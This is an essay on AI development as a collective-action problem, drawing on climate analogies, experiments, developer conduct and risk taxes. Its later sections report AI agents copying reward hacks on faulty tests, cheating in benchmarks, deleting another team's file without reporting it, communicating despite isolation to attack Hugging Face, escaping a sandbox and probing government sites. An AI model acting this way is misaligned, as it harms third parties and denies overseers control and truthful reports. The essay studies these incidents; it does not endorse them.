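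Better knowledge could help too, which is a reason to fund research into when AI systems become dangerous. But it may help only if it reduces the uncertainty enough. In this experiment, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 made almost no difference, though a comparable reduction in real uncertainty would be a great scientific achievement. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warnings of climate tipping points can be wrong and tend to come too late to leave much time to act. Tests of AI systems have similar weaknesses.

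*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews later experiments of this kind and reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. People who believe that AI has a dangerous threshold may therefore be more careful than people who expect only gradual harm, though perhaps not careful enough to stay below the threshold.

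### When someone else will probably do it anyway

In the climate games, players harmed themselves and each other. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied harm to a third party. Participants could receive money for agreeing to the killing of mice. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and eight mice died if at least one member agreed. A significantly larger share agreed in the groups.

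This is an experimental version of the AI labs' argument that "if we don't, someone else will". A person in a group of eight who refuses saves eight mice if the other seven also refuse, and none otherwise. If each of the others has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing, all seven refuse only about 8 per cent of the time, so refusing saves about 0.7 mice on average, compared with one mouse for certain when deciding alone.

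The same arithmetic can also give the opposite result. If each of the others had only a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, refusing would save nearly four mice on average, so a person who cared about the outcome should be more careful in a group than alone. Being in a group therefore gives people an excuse only if they think each of the others is more than about 26 per cent likely to agree. On this reasoning, a developer that believed its rivals to be careful would have more reason to be careful itself.

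The group rule, under which all eight mice die if even one person agrees, would cause most of the extra deaths even if people were no more willing to agree than when deciding separately. When eight people decide separately and each has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing, between two and three mice die on average. Under the group rule, the same eight people have a 94 per cent chance of killing all eight mice.

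The experiment fits AI risk better where one launch might be enough to cause a catastrophe, because one person's agreement was enough to kill all the mice. That makes it closer to the developers' gamble than to car exhaust. If more than one person in a group agreed, any one of them could have refused without saving the mice, but a person who was the only one to agree caused all the deaths.

### People and language models as rival developers

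In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people recruited online played in pairs as rival technology companies. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more units of money per round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and the two split the prize if they were level.

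Unsafe choices also created a risk of a "setback", in which the winner lost everything earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk. The loser faced no risk of a setback.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect to earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 if it was 60 per cent, and 7 if it was 90 per cent. A player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe could expect about 5, because the rival took the lead and won the prize. So when the maximum risk was 90 per cent, Safe was a much better choice for a player who trusted the rival to choose it too, but a slightly worse one for a player who did not.

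From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they were not. The researchers had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often they chose Unsafe, but found no sign of this. Players in the 10 per cent condition, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often than the rest.

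The rival's behavior did predict recklessness. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times higher if the rival had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that it may not be causal. Still, it is consistent with players being careful only as long as others are, and it agrees with the models in which trust decides the outcome.

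The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead was associated with safer choices only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, and that effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. In a simpler version, the association was slightly in the opposite direction.

This experiment also leaves out the shared danger, because a setback hurt only the winner. It shows that competition can make people reckless even when they would bear all the harm themselves, which is a separate problem from the externality. In Gan's model, the two are also separate, and competition causes more of the damage.

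Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was close to that at 54 per cent. GPT-5-nano (17 per cent), Claude Sonnet 5 (22 per cent) and Claude Opus 5 (33 per cent) chose it less often, while the three Gemini models chose it more often, at 73 to 83 per cent. People differed widely from each other, whereas most of the models stuck to one or two patterns of play.

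These numbers are weak evidence about AI companies. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. That model was not among the seven, and larger ones might do better.

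Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither rate rose or fell steadily, but the payoffs changed along with the number of players, so the comparison can't establish whether more developers mean more danger.

### Small groups, small sums and strangers

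The groups of people in these experiments had at most ten members. That is fairly close to the number of companies building the most capable AI, but far from the billions of people who burn fuel. The experiments are therefore better evidence about a race between a few developers than about a true Type-2b vulnerability.

The stakes were also small, at most a few tens of euros. In theory this need not matter much, because the break-even point in the poker-chip game depends on the ratio of the loss to the cost of a chip, and multiplying every sum by a million would not change that ratio. In practice, people might take more care when lives are at stake, or less when they could become billionaires, and researchers cannot find out which with an experiment that costs a few thousand euros.

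Other features of the laboratory probably make cooperation look harder than it is. The players were students or online workers who did not know each other and would never meet again, and the students who broke their pledges faced no legal or commercial consequences. AI companies deal with each other for years and can often see what their rivals release and respond to it. These conditions make restraint possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. AI companies can also sign contracts, their employees may object or resign, their customers may leave, and governments can fine them.

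But the climate games also made cooperation easier in one respect, because all players had the same amount to lose and together they bore the entire loss. The owners of an AI company would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe. If groups of ten often fail to protect themselves, there is little reason to expect small groups to do better at protecting eight billion outsiders, unless something other than self-interest moves them.

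### Failures that spread between AI systems

The earlier estimates of cumulative risk started by assuming that each AI system fails independently of the others. Systems may instead fail together because they share training data, or because they increasingly work together and can pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this second possibility in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools).

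The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. They had instructions not to get around the tests and to report any problem they could not solve. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code designed to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of work, 94 per cent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. If two agents each cheated independently 7 per cent of the time, both would cheat in about one case in 200. If the second always saw the first one's accepted cheat and copied it 94 per cent of the time, this would rise to about one case in 15.

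Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Although no work carried an "accepted" label, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The share of cheats reached 30 per cent within four rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but only 12 per cent when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

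A shared flaw is present in every copy from the start, but a cheat has to spread, so people can slow or stop it. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The effect also varied by model. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheats might therefore spread less easily through a network of different models than through one built from a single model, though Vaid did not test mixed networks.

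Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Passing a faulty test is also far less serious than causing a catastrophe. But if more serious failures can spread in the same way, the harm from a deployment depends partly on how many other systems can see its work. A developer that releases a slightly unreliable agent would then also make other companies' agents less reliable, and testing the agent in isolation before release would not reveal this effect.

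## What developers do, and what experts say

AI companies have far more at stake than the students and online workers in those experiments, and much of what they do is public. In 2025 and 2026 they shortened tests, had accidents, halted some of their training and asked governments for new laws. Their conduct supports the idea that competition makes developers take risks. But most of the danger seems to come from a few powerful companies rather than many small contributors.

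### A few developers and a great many users

By Second Thoughts' count, only five companies have been able to afford to build the most capable AI. Others make open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, has reports on 78 models, but there are far fewer decision-makers than models. The four newest reports, all from one week in November 2026, cover models from two companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

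The businesses that use these models far outnumber the companies that make them, and they work in almost every part of the economy. Each business decides which tasks to give an AI system and how closely to supervise it. But if a thousand businesses use the same hosted model, its developer can correct a flaw for all of them at once.

If only a frontier system could cause a catastrophe, a few companies could remove most of the danger by stopping, at least until others caught up. In that case, the first of the four claims, that many actors matter, looks false. The claim is much stronger for gradual disempowerment, because thousands of firms decide separately how much human work and oversight to give up.

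Far fewer companies extract oil and coal than burn them, so having few producers does not by itself make AI unlike climate change. The more important difference is that a single frontier model might do all the damage.

### Less time for testing

Some of the clearest signs of haste date from the spring of 2025. In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, when it had once allowed months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, calling it experimental, and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. In both cases the public had to rely on the company's word that a fast release was safe, though neither case proves that a model was dangerous.

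Some reports since then have been prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, the date Gray Swan lists for the two GPT-6.2 models. It covers OpenAI's internal use of the models as well as their capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. But outsiders cannot tell from a report's timing whether the testers had enough time.

Some safety policies explicitly provide for what a developer may do if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly said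 that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival's conduct posed a serious risk to the world, on the grounds that this would add only a small amount of risk.

A driver can argue that their own exhaust makes little difference, but the same argument often fails for an AI developer. Suppose two developers' systems each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, releasing the second system nearly doubles the total risk, from 5 to 9.75 per cent. The second release adds little only if both systems would fail for the same reason, or if the first is already very likely to cause a catastrophe. If the first system's risk were 90 per cent, the second would add half a percentage point.

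Such clauses might also discourage a rival from moving first, as the threat of retaliation does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The clauses are better evidence of what companies expect of each other than of what companies have done, because a company can write an exception without ever using it.

### How often released models cheat

Gray Swan's tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it fools the scoring system instead of doing the job, or crosses a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this. Whoever assigned the task got the space and the other team lost its work, which is an externality on a very small scale.

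Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
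| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the plausible ranges are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan paid for the tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Cheating rates vary so widely between models that a small part of the market could account for most of the cheating. If 95 per cent of all tasks went to a model that cheats as rarely as GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5 per cent to one that cheats as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, about four-fifths of the cheating would come from the 5 per cent. A regulator could therefore get most of the benefit of reducing this kind of cheating by dealing with a few models, whereas a climate regulator has to cut the emissions of a great many people.

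The results also suggest that developers can reduce cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. Customers do not want an agent that only pretends to have finished a job, so a developer that reduces cheating can expect to sell more. It has much less to gain from fixing a flaw that would harm only people who are not its customers.

A low score is also only one measure of safety. Google's newest models were among the best when Gray Swan tested how well agents resist instructions hidden in the material they read. A regulator would have to decide how to weigh one weakness against another.

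### One company's agents

The most serious incident on record involved OpenAI, whose models now cheat least in Gray Swan's test. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

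This resembles a Type-2b disaster on a tiny scale in one respect. Each of 700 agents did a little, and METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. But some agents put their own tasks at risk to run experiments that produced information for the rest, whereas people in the climate games held back and left it to others to contribute.

But OpenAI set up the test and could have stopped all 700 agents at once. The agents were not independent actors, just as the email assistant's billion messages in Critch and Russell's story were not independent decisions. The attack was also easy to trace. Faisal reports that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and that OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. The incident is therefore better described as one firm's large error, though the harm was far below Bostrom's threshold.

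KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story from September, reports that OpenAI was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said separately that what appeared to be OpenAI agents had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

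Other companies' models show similar tendencies. Stokel-Walker reported in August that a British evaluation had found Anthropic and OpenAI agents taking unauthorized actions online (*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a set of British security tests took forbidden shortcuts. When testers asked them afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

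Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not prompt any model to cheat. It used another AI model to review each agent's reasoning and actions. AISI warns that this monitor may have missed cases, so the true rates could be higher.

If several companies train agents that behave like this, each runs a similar risk of a serious accident. This resembles the developers' gamble, the mixed case between Type-2a and Type-2b.

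### Two pauses without a common rule

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, though a developer in a race should find it hard to stop alone. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI also moved resources to safety work. In September it halted training of its latest models again, hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites. It promised to resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again as AI develops.

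A few days after the second pause began, OpenAI set itself a stricter standard in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a "safety case", a full argument from evidence of the kind common in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it has not reached that level and treats it as an aspiration.

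These pauses count against the simplest version of the incentive argument, in which no company ever slows down before its rivals do. They also contradict Tan's prediction that a warning shot would not slow a race unless governments changed the payoffs. But neither pause seems to have held OpenAI back for long. It had resumed training by late September after the first pause, and it released GPT-6.2 less than eight weeks after the second began. OpenAI has shown that it will accept a small delay after an accident, but nobody knows whether it would accept a six-month delay that let a competitor overtake it.

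The pauses also suggest that OpenAI does not see itself as a minor contributor. A company that stops training a model with a known fault can prevent that model from causing an accident, so restraint is more worthwhile than in a true Type-2b case.

Holding back a public release achieves less. The model that prompted the August pause was unreleased, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test. A restricted release can keep a model away from criminals and give outside testers more time, but it does not protect against a misaligned model that can escape from its developer.

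OpenAI may have had other reasons to slow down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported in September that heavy use of one of OpenAI's models had left the company short of computing power, and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing a training run, because it can use the chips for something else. The shortage may have had nothing to do with the pauses, but outsiders cannot rule out that it did.

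### Calls for a common rule

Siddiqui also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be hard to reach. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust rules. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, notes that Congress had already written an antitrust bill that the companies wanted, but that the House was about to vote on a bill about data centres' electricity costs instead.

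In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building new AI.

Dario Amodei published more detailed proposals in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the rules would apply to all frontier companies and that they were poorly received outside Anthropic.

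Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, calls the waiting period a "speed limit" and says Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is what one would expect from a company with an incentive problem. It accepts a short delay alone and would accept one four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too. But if Anthropic needs two weeks to prepare a new model for such work anyway, the 14-day wait doesn't slow it down, and we can infer little from it.

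When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who shaped the administration's hands-off policy on AI, replied that companies like Amodei's are the frontier and need nobody's permission to slow down. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, similarly said that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. He also opposed a moratorium and warned about China.

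Sacks is right that a leading company can act alone, but in Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. The ability to slow down alone is therefore a poor argument against a rule for everyone.

Sacks's second objection was to the November plan, which he called "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, shares some of this suspicion and thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design AI regulation. But he draws the opposite conclusion from Sacks, and thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation.

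Parts of Amodei's plan could help Anthropic by burdening smaller competitors more. If an outside assessment cost $10 million, it would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year and 10 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. But a company near the front that wanted rules to protect its position would be unlikely to start with the speed limit, which would delay only companies that have a much stronger new model and give those behind them time to catch up.

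The money involved makes it easy to suspect either motive. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. One per cent of that is $13 billion, so shareholders could lose a lot from a slowdown or gain a lot from rules that weakened competitors. The employees who signed the letter may own shares too, though few can expect to decide what the rules say.

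Barnett argued that companies trapped in a race should be lobbying for measures to slow everyone down, and some now are. Axios reports that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call in September. This makes it more likely that the incentive problem is real, but it doesn't make the companies' proposals good, because even a trapped company will prefer the way out that suits it best. In climate negotiations, governments that agree on the need to cut emissions likewise argue for years about who should cut them.

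### What 272 experts think

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers.

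One of the 24 risks was competition, meaning a race in which developers or states become more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied for the highest average severity. The experts also estimated the probabilities of catastrophic harm if things continue as they are and if companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
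| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition | 16.6% | 7% |

Precautions reduce the figure for competition by nearly three-fifths, proportionally more than for any other risk in the table. The experts may therefore think competition is comparatively easy to correct. Saeri and colleagues are careful about such readings, because a risk that starts high has more room to fall and each expert may have imagined different precautions. The first reason matters less here, because competition had the lowest starting figure of the five.

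Of the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent even with precautions, three would mostly build up over time: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. These are closer to Type-2b than a single runaway system is. The survey therefore somewhat supports the view that harms that build up slowly are harder to prevent, although dangerous capabilities and weapons also stayed at 12 per cent.

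None of these percentages measures the chance of devastation in Bostrom's sense. For Saeri and colleagues, a catastrophe could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is less than a thousandth of Bostrom's threshold, and $100 billion is about a thousandth of a year's world output. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

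The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how exposed different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. AI users and the wider public got a median of 4 or 5 for exposure to nearly every risk. Developers of general-purpose AI typically got 3 or 4, and the danger to them was mostly from lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage. These developers got 4 or 5 for responsibility on almost every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. The affected public usually got 2 or 3.

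Externalities should produce this pattern, in which the people who can prevent the harm are not the ones who suffer most of it. But aircraft and medicines show the same pattern, since passengers and patients are most exposed while makers and regulators are responsible. Saeri and colleagues say that those industries connect the two groups through mandatory standards, enforcement and liability. Comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing.

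Many of the experts evidently do not see AI as a problem with millions of equally important contributors. One compared it to social media, where individuals share false stories but the platforms are the best place to intervene. However, the survey cannot show how many actors cause the danger. Its definition of responsibility combined causing a harm with having the ability and duty to prevent it, so an expert could give regulators a 5 for a danger that only companies had created.

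Saeri and colleagues interpret their results as a collective-action problem. This is a reasonable reading, since some experts mentioned race pressures in their comments, but they did not test it against other explanations. The sample may also over-represent worried experts. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part, and others nominated themselves. In earlier research, specialists often gave higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than the most accurate forecasters did.

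### Motives that outsiders cannot see

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or planned remedies. They could therefore say a good deal about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but much less about why OpenAI had run the test that way.

Even a count of accidents may mislead. Most of the known ones involve OpenAI, which could mean that it took more risks than its rivals, or that it looked harder for problems and disclosed more of what it found. If the public blames whichever company reports the most accidents, the others have a reason to report fewer.

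The claim that each developer gains by taking risks is partly about what it would do without rivals, which nobody can observe directly. The closest comparison is between OpenAI's earlier and later releases. It spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, when it had a clear lead, and by 2025 it was reportedly allowing days for testing. Competition could explain the change, but so could better automated tests or smaller differences between successive models. Lawsuits over the incidents may reveal internal messages that show what managers believed about the danger and about their rivals when they made these decisions.

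## Could a price on risk correct the incentives?

A government can tax what a company does without knowing why. A carbon tax makes coal more expensive for greedy and careless factory owners alike, and gives both a reason to burn less. If AI deployment is a similar problem, a price on risk might correct developers' incentives even though nobody can see their motives.

### What carbon prices have achieved

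Governments price carbon by taxing emissions or by issuing a limited number of permits that companies can trade. In 2010 these taxes and permits covered 7 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions*. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 policies, which cover just over 29 per cent of all greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. The policies raised $107 billion in 2025. That is only about $2 for each of the more than 50 billion tonnes the world emits a year, because most emissions carry no price and companies receive many permits free.

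Carbon prices reduce emissions. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon pricing schemes. On average, emissions were 10.4 per cent lower than they would have been without the scheme, or 6.8 per cent lower after correcting for the tendency to publish mainly striking results. Higher prices did not clearly cut emissions more. China's pilot schemes, with average prices of $3 to $8 a tonne, cut emissions by about 13 per cent, while British Columbia's $18 tax cut them by about 5 per cent. These figures measure the effect of introducing a price, and the review found only nine studies of how emissions respond to the price level.

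*Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (Fernández Salguero, 2025) combined 21 earlier reviews and also found a moderate effect, limited by low prices and an oversupply of permits. Carbon prices are politically fragile too. Australia repealed its carbon tax after two years, and Canada ended its federal fuel charge in April 2025. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* gives the end of Canada's charge as the main reason carbon tax revenue fell by 20 per cent worldwide.

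A similar success with AI might not be enough. In the earlier example of 500 independent releases, cancelling a tenth of them would lower the total risk only from 39 to 36 per cent. If everyone's safety depends on the most reckless developer, cancelling a tenth of the releases would help only if that developer's releases were among them.

### Why countries leave the cost to others

The economist William Nordhaus explains the low prices with a simple model. The right carbon price equals the worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions, but a country that considers only its own interest multiplies that damage by its share of the world economy. With ten equal countries, each would charge a tenth of the right price. Using countries' actual sizes, Nordhaus estimates in *Climate Clubs* (2015) that the average would be about 12 per cent.

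Voluntary treaties help little. When two countries agree to count the damage they do to each other in setting their carbon prices, both raise their price and both gain. But each new member pushes the price further above what a country would choose alone, which makes leaving more tempting. In Nordhaus's model with identical countries, the only stable groups have two or three members.

The same reasoning applies to a tax on AI risk. Suppose a release adds a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone. At the earlier value of $8,000 trillion for all human lives, the expected loss is $8 billion. A country with 4 per cent of the world's people would bear $320 million of that, while the company's owners, in the earlier example, counted only $10,000. Even a purely selfish government would therefore want a tax 32,000 times the loss the owners take into account. The world's loss is only 25 times the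 country's, so in proportional terms most of the gap is between the company and its own country.

That is a reason for only modest optimism about national action. A selfish government would also count far more of the damage from exhaust than a driver does, yet governments still leave most emissions unpriced. A government that sees AI as a contest with a rival state may prefer its companies to take the risk.

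### How the ozone treaty differed

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a much more encouraging precedent. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, and the treaty required countries to phase them out. It has eliminated more than 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*.

Scott Barrett, who later helped run the experiments with uncertain thresholds, compared this treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Kyoto required few countries to cut their emissions and had no effective penalty. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 per cent of it. But the country had to agree to its next limit, so it could hold out for a generous one and escape the penalty. Canada joined, and by 2005 its emissions were 30 per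 cent above its target.

Members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, agreed not to trade in CFCs, or in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. They never had to carry out this threat, which was credible because a trade ban would also stop production from moving to non-members (Barrett, 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). Rich countries paid poorer ones' compliance costs, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

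The treaty also had a great deal of luck. Only 46 countries ratified it at first, but they included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the old one. Gareau's *critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (2010) calls this a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers and contrasts it with the delayed phase-out of methyl bromide, a pesticide.

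Frontier AI, like the ozone problem, involves few producers, so an agreement between a few governments could cover all of them. But frontier models, like fossil fuels, look hard to replace. Replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, whereas no company has a safe substitute that does the same work as a frontier model. Gradual disempowerment resembles the fossil fuel problem even more closely, because many firms are adopting AI and each has its own reasons to continue.

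Much therefore depends on how expensive safety will be. The fall in cheating between two of Anthropic's Opus models suggests some improvements may be affordable. A treaty requiring safety could work much as the Montreal Protocol did if developers found a cheap way to make powerful systems reliably safe, but negotiations would probably resemble those over the Kyoto Protocol if safety meant giving up years of progress.

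The Montreal Protocol also shows how an exemption can become a problem. It does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that production uses them up. Rising emissions of these chemicals, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). A rule that covered only public releases of AI would leave a similar gap for systems that companies use internally.

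### The size of the tax

For catastrophic risk, the Pigouvian tax on a release would be:

tax = added probability of catastrophe × loss to society.

Strictly, the government should subtract the owners' own expected loss, but that loss is too small to matter. With a loss of $8,000 trillion, the tax would be as follows.

| Added risk | Tax | Effect on a company that expects to earn $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
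| One in ten thousand | $800 billion | It cancels the release |
| One in a million | $8 billion | It cancels the release unless it can raise its prices a great deal |
| One in a billion | $8 million | It pays less than 1 per cent of its profit and goes ahead |

A company would pay a tax on risk before releasing an AI system, whether or not anything later went wrong. This is the tax's main attraction, because nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

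The right tax is hard to set because it depends on a number that experts know only to within several orders of magnitude. The tax in the top row is 100,000 times the tax in the bottom row, and no existing test could show which row is correct. Averaging the rows does not help much, because most of the argument would then be about how seriously to take the most pessimistic estimate, the top row. If a regulator considered the three rows equally likely, the tax would be about $269 billion, nearly all of it from the top row. If the regulator gave the top row only a 1 per cent chance and split the rest equally, the tax would be about $12 billion.

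At the high end, the tax amounts to a ban. A charge of $800 billion is more than 60 per cent of what Anthropic was worth when it went public, and no company would pay it to release one model. If the estimate is right, the release should be blocked, because it would do far more harm than good. But a government that wanted to block it could ban it directly, without having to defend an exact figure in court.

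The middle row shows a different problem, which is that a tax can stop a release that would benefit society overall. In the earlier example the release was also worth $50 billion to users, so at a risk of one in a million society would gain $51 billion and lose $8 billion. But an $8 billion tax would stop the release if the company could collect only $1 billion. The company might be able to charge more if its competitors had to pay the same tax, but it still could not charge for benefits that reach people who never buy its product. Barnett's point about the benefits of AI therefore matters for the design of a tax, because a government that charges developers for the harm they do to others and ignores the good could block releases that it ought to allow.

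The tax is also awkward to apply when the probability a developer adds depends on what other developers do. In the earlier example of five developers and a hidden limit, the developer that goes furthest adds 20 percentage points to the risk and the other four add nothing, so the first would owe $1,600 trillion and the rest would owe nothing. If two developers tied for furthest, neither would owe any tax, because neither would add any risk given what the other had done.

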